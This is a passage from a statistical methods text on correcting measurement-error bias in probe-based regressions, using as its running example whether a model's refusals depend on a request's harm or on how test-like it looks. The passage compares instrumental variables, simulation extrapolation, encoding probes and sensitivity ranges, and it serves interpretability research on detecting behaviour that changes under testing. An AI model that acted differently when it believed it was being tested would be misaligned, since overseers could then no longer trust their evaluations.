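In the running example, suppose the other causes of refusal have variance 1, which takes the place of s². The average squared gap is 1.21 for the uncorrected coefficients and 1.5 for the true effects, so ordinary regression gives the wrong answer. Dividing each gap by its expected value (1.09 and 1.5) gives a ratio of 1.11 for the uncorrected coefficients and exactly 1 for the true effects, and no other coefficients give a ratio below 1.

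This method needs s² as well as E. In a genetic study, s is a published standard error. In a regression across requests, s would have to cover every other cause of refusal, and the method overcorrects if the researcher assumes too small a value. The method is better suited to averaged changes from prompt edits, because the number of base requests determines their standard errors, provided the edits affect refusal only through the features in the model.

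In October 2026, Grant and colleagues compared several methods in simulations with very weak instruments. They simulated two exposures and usually 60 variants, with 10,000 people in the exposure sample and another 10,000 in the outcome sample. They ran each setting 1,000 times. In their main simulations, the ordinary F-statistics were about 10 to 20, but the conditional F-statistics ranged from 0.5 to 3.4. The weakness came from correlated genetic effects, measurement error in both exposures, or one exposure acting through the other.

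The comparison included the standard weighted regression, two programs that minimise Q(θ) (GRAPPLE and MVMR-GMM), and the stabilised estimator by Wu and colleagues. Grant and colleagues also introduced a Bayesian method, MVMR-Pony. It uses the same likelihood but assigns prior distributions to the unknown quantities and averages over all values compatible with the data, whereas the other programs search for a single best value. Averaging can help when Q(θ) is nearly flat and a search has trouble converging.

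- With correlated genetic effects, MVMR-Pony kept its false positives and its interval coverage at the intended rates. The weighted regression and MVMR-GMM had more false positives and detected the real cause less often.
- With little or no measurement error, MVMR-GMM had the smallest average error. As measurement error grew, the average error of MVMR-Pony stayed fairly low while that of the other methods rose.
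- With mediation, the weighted regression and MVMR-GMM detected effects most often, but the intervals from MVMR-Pony contained the true effect at closer to the intended rate.

When Grant and colleagues assumed that the errors in the two exposures were uncorrelated, GRAPPLE and the stabilised estimator were badly biased, but both improved greatly once they included the correlation. MVMR-Pony mostly did well without the error correlation, except when the genetic effects had a strong negative correlation. This is encouraging for probes, because a researcher will rarely know how the errors of two probes are correlated.

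The results favour MVMR-Pony, but they come from the team that developed it. Grant and colleagues define bias as the absolute difference between the estimate and the truth, so their averages seem to include random scatter as well as bias, which favours methods that avoid extreme estimates. All the main simulations used valid instruments. Grant and colleagues also expect the other methods to perform about as well when conditional F-statistics are closer to 10. More importantly for probes, every method in the comparison takes the error variances as given. A Bayesian researcher could put a prior on E, but more requests would not determine its value, because features and noise cannot be separated from the readings alone.

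### Simulation extrapolation

Another approach is to add more noise on purpose, watch what happens to the coefficients, and extrapolate back to zero noise. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* describes the procedure, which for the harm reading would be:

1. Choose some multipliers, such as 0, 1 and 2. For a multiplier m, add a random number with variance m × 0.5 to every harm reading.
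2. Fit the regression, repeat with new random numbers many times, and average the coefficients.
3. Plot the average coefficients against m, fit a curve, and follow it back to m = −1, where the total error variance would be zero.

The method works with ordinary software and any kind of regression, including logistic regression. But as *A double SIMEX approach for bivariate random-effects meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies* states, the error variance must be known or closely approximated. The result also depends on the curve used for extrapolation. The table shows the average coefficients in the running example and in the version where both readings have independent errors with variance 0.5. The extrapolation uses a quadratic curve, a common choice.

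| Multiplier m | Harm, one noisy reading | Test-likeness, one noisy reading | Harm, two noisy readings | Test-likeness, two noisy readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.645 | 0.332 | 0.214 |
| 1 | 0.265 | 0.588 | 0.405 | 0.238 |
| 0 (the original data) | 0.419 | 0.465 | 0.534 | 0.248 |
| −1, extrapolated | 0.655 | 0.276 | 0.720 | 0.245 |
| −1, truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With one noisy reading, the quadratic curve removes less than half of the false effect. A curve of the form a/(b + m) would recover the harm effect exactly, and adding a constant to that form would recover the test-likeness effect exactly.

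With two noisy readings, extrapolating to zero noise leaves the false effect almost unchanged. The false effect is largest at intermediate reliability, and this example starts close to that peak. Adding noise therefore hardly changes the coefficient, and the extrapolation cannot detect from those results that the coefficient would drop to zero if the noise were removed.

*Measurement errors in control risk regression* applies the method to two noisy variables whose error covariance is known. For probes, the added noise would have to match the full error covariance matrix, including any correlation between the probes' errors. If the researcher adds independent noise when the real errors are correlated, extrapolating the curve back to zero error gives the wrong estimate. Random noise also cannot reproduce leakage.

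### A second probe as an instrument

If nobody knows the error variance, a second reading of the same feature can take its place. The researcher trains another harm probe on separate texts and uses its reading as an instrument for the first:

1. Regress the first harm reading on the second harm reading and on test-likeness, and keep the predicted values.
2. Regress refusal on the predicted values and test-likeness.

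If the two probes' errors are independent, the prediction contains none of the first probe's error. In the running example, using it gives the correct coefficients without any estimate of the error variance. As an instrument, the second reading corrects only for measurement error. It varies with everything that harm varies with, so it does not correct for unmeasured causes of refusal.

*When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) applies a split-sample version of this idea to variables produced by machine learning. It revisits a study of over half a million speeches in the German parliament, which had found that speeches with language more typical of women's topics drew fewer reactions. For most outcomes, the correction increased the estimated effect by 50 to 100%. The potential bias is therefore not always small, although a larger estimate is not necessarily a better one.

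Researchers who standardise their readings to a variance of 1 need a further adjustment. Dividing the harm reading by its standard deviation (√1.5, or 1.22) multiplies its coefficient by 1.22, so the instrumental estimate is 1.22 when the true effect is 1. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* solves this by splitting a trait's indicators into two halves, calculating a score from each, and multiplying the instrumental estimate by the square root of the correlation between the scores. Here that correlation is 0.67 and its square root is 0.82, so the corrected estimate is 1.22 × 0.82 = 1. With several noisy traits, each gets its own instrument and correction factor.

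The paper's main example tests whether people who know more about politics feel a stronger duty to vote. With four quiz questions answered by 3,059 people, ordinary regression gives a slope of about 0.42, the unadjusted instrument 1.14, and the adjusted instrument 0.62. A full joint model of the quiz answers and the outcome gives 0.67. The adjustment therefore brings the instrument's slope close to the joint model's, but both methods assume that the quiz questions have independent errors.

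The best evidence on whether that assumption suits probes comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They trained probes on 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true, and checked whether probes on different models accepted the same false claims. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers, but their errors were no more independent. Errors had an average correlation of 0.28 for probes that use the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, compared with 0.25 for the models' own answers.

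Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for these probes, and from 0.42 to 0.35 for logistic regression probes. Gorbett and colleagues also trained the two probes on separate halves of the data, as someone building an instrument would. The correlation fell by only 0.043 for the logistic probes and did not fall for the others. They suggest that some claims are hard for every model, for instance because they are popular misconceptions.

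These figures compare probes on different models. Two harm probes on the same model would read the same activation, including whatever is wrong or missing in it, so their errors are probably more strongly correlated. The figures also describe yes-or-no mistakes on false claims and may not carry over to continuous readings. They still give an idea of the consequences, and the table shows what the second-probe method returns in the running example when both harm probes have an error variance of 0.5.

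| Correlation between the two harm probes' errors | Coefficient on harm | Coefficient on test-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

At 0.28, almost half of the false effect remains, and at 1 the correction does nothing.

Strong agreement between two measurements is a poor reason to choose one as an instrument for the other. Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, had language models rate how much AI could help with thousands of work tasks, and used one model's ratings as an instrument for another's. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with Claude Sonnet 4's but only 0.41 with GPT-4o-mini's. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments. They are stronger instruments, but the extra agreement may well come from shared errors, and the method requires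 the errors to be independent. In the wage regression, the correction raised the main coefficient from 0.080 to 0.100. Espinal Maya takes this as evidence of classical error, but other kinds of error would also explain the increase.

A researcher can make the errors more independent by having the second probe read a paraphrase of the request, but the two readings would still share any leakage that comes from labels in which harm and test-likeness go together. If half of test-likeness leaks into both harm readings, the method returns coefficients of 1 for harm and −0.5 for test-likeness, when the correct values are 1 and 0. The method also overcorrects probes that already compensate for their own noise. With two probes of the least-squares kind described above, whose noise is independent, it returns 2.39 and −1.11.

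### Class labels as instruments

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, looked for an instrument in the training data. They worked with concept bottleneck models, which predict human-readable concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, from an image and then use those concepts to predict the class, in this case the species. Something irrelevant to the species, such as the setting of the photograph, might affect both the image and the concept annotations. The model would then learn the setting as part of the concept.

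Their method has three steps:

1. Predict each concept from the species alone, which in effect replaces every annotation with the average for that species.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the image.
3. Predict the species from the network's output.

Averaging within a species removes any noise or confounding that is unrelated to species. In a standard dataset of 200 bird species and 312 concepts, 112 concepts were easier to predict from the image than from the species. Bahadori and Heckerman interpret this as a sign of such noise or confounding. In simulations, their method came closer to the true concepts than ordinary training, which stayed biased even with more data. Their method recovered the concepts perfectly only when the confounding and the labels affected entirely separate dimensions.

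The class label is a valid instrument only if it meets the three conditions from genetics. Relevance is easy to accept, since species differ in wing colour. Independence is an assumption of the method and is doubtful even for birds, because ducks are usually photographed near water. Exclusion fails in Bahadori and Heckerman's own causal diagram, which allows the species to affect the image directly as well as through the concepts. They therefore attribute as much as possible to the concepts first and leave the rest to the direct path. This is a sensible way to build an explanation, but it would overstate the effect of a concept that is merely correlated with the direct path.

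The label must also take enough different values. The averages for 200 species vary in at most 199 independent ways, which is too few to separate 312 concepts. With two classes, the averaged concepts each take only two values, so they are all perfectly collinear.

In the refusal example, the closest equivalent of the class label would be refusal itself, but using it would be circular because refusal is the outcome to be explained. A topic label such as "weapons" or "medicine" would avoid this problem and reduce random noise by averaging over many requests. However, like the source of a request, it would probably fail the exclusion condition, because developers train models to refuse some topics more strictly than others.

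### Putting the activations on the outcome side

Random noise in the outcome causes no bias, so one could reverse the regression and predict the activations from labelled features. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, call this an encoding probe. They fit a regression that reconstructs the activations from all the features together, then refit it without one group of features and record how much the unexplained variance rises. The rise measures what that group adds to the prediction beyond the other features.

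An encoding probe's results can differ sharply from an ordinary probe's. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But the speaker accounted for little of the activation, and removing it from the encoding probe worsened the probe's predictions less than removing the features that describe speech sounds. When other researchers' base model was fine-tuned to identify speakers, its top layers encoded almost nothing but the speaker.

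Shen and colleagues also tested whether models represent grammar or only the words that go with it. In the text model BERT and in the speech models, removing grammatical features increased the unexplained variance even when the regression included features for the words. They conclude that grammar contributes independently.

This conclusion is open to the same problem that encoding probes are meant to avoid. An encoding probe treats the noisy activations as the outcome, but its explanatory variables are the labels, which can contain errors too. Shen and colleagues represent words with a fixed set of word vectors, which they describe as a proxy. If those vectors miss some of what BERT represents about a word, and grammar is correlated with the missing part, the regression will attribute some of that part's effect to grammar. The arithmetic is the same as before. If an activation depends only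 on harm and the harm labels have an error variance of 0.5, the regression still gives test-likeness a coefficient of 0.465.

Even with perfect labels, an encoding probe measures how much of the activation a feature accounts for, whereas a regression of refusal on features estimates how refusal varies with each feature. These can differ because later layers might not use a large component of the activation, or might depend heavily on a small one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational and cannot show what the model uses. They also warn that the ranking of features depends on how many numbers represent each one. An encoding probe is still useful for checking whether a layer distinguishes harm from test-likeness at all, which a researcher would want to know before trying to separate their effects on refusal.

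### Reporting a range of assumed errors

Since the error covariance is usually uncertain, a researcher can apply a correction under many assumptions about it and report all the results. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* recommends this when there are no validation data, and takes the assumed error variance from earlier studies or expert judgement. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* does something similar, subtracting different fractions of its estimated error matrix, from none to all of it. For probes, it would be wise to try subtracting more than the full estimate as well, because repeated readings tend to miss part of the error.

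The table applies the subtraction method to the running example. Every row uses the same readings and refusals, and only the assumption about the harm reading differs.

| Assumed error variance | Implied reliability | Corrected effect of harm | Corrected effect of test-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 (the truth) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
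| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.38 | −0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 2.25 | −1.00 |

Overestimating the error variance distorts the corrected effects more than underestimating it, because those effects grow at an increasing rate as the assumed variance rises. The data set an upper limit on the assumed variance. If refusal has a total variance of 2, an error variance above about 0.76 would require the two features to explain more than 100% of the variance in refusal.

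Suppose repeated readings show that the error variance is at least 0.3, and the researcher considers anything above 0.6 implausible. The effect of harm then lies between 0.64 and 1.38, and the effect of test-likeness between −0.31 and 0.29. The researcher can report that harm raises refusal, but can't say whether test-likeness raises it, lowers it or has no effect. Each estimate also needs a confidence interval, which gets wider as the assumed error grows.

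The range should also cover correlated errors. In the version where both readings have independent errors with variance 0.5, the corrected effects are 1 and 0 under the right assumptions. If the researcher wrongly assumes that the errors have a correlation of 0.28, the corrected effects become 0.84 and 0.25. Uncertainty of that size about the correlation is enough to create or hide a moderate effect of test-likeness.

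If the harm reading contains ℓ times test-likeness, the researcher can correct for this leakage by first correcting for noise and then adding ℓ times the harm coefficient to the test-likeness coefficient. With a leakage of 0.5, coefficients of 1 for harm and −0.5 for test-likeness become 1 and 0. Edits that change test-likeness but not harm would give a direct estimate of ℓ. Without such edits, the researcher can at least work out how much leakage would fully explain the apparent effect of test-likeness. If the coefficients after the noise correction are 0.8 for harm and −0.2 for test-likeness, a leakage of 0.25 would be enough.
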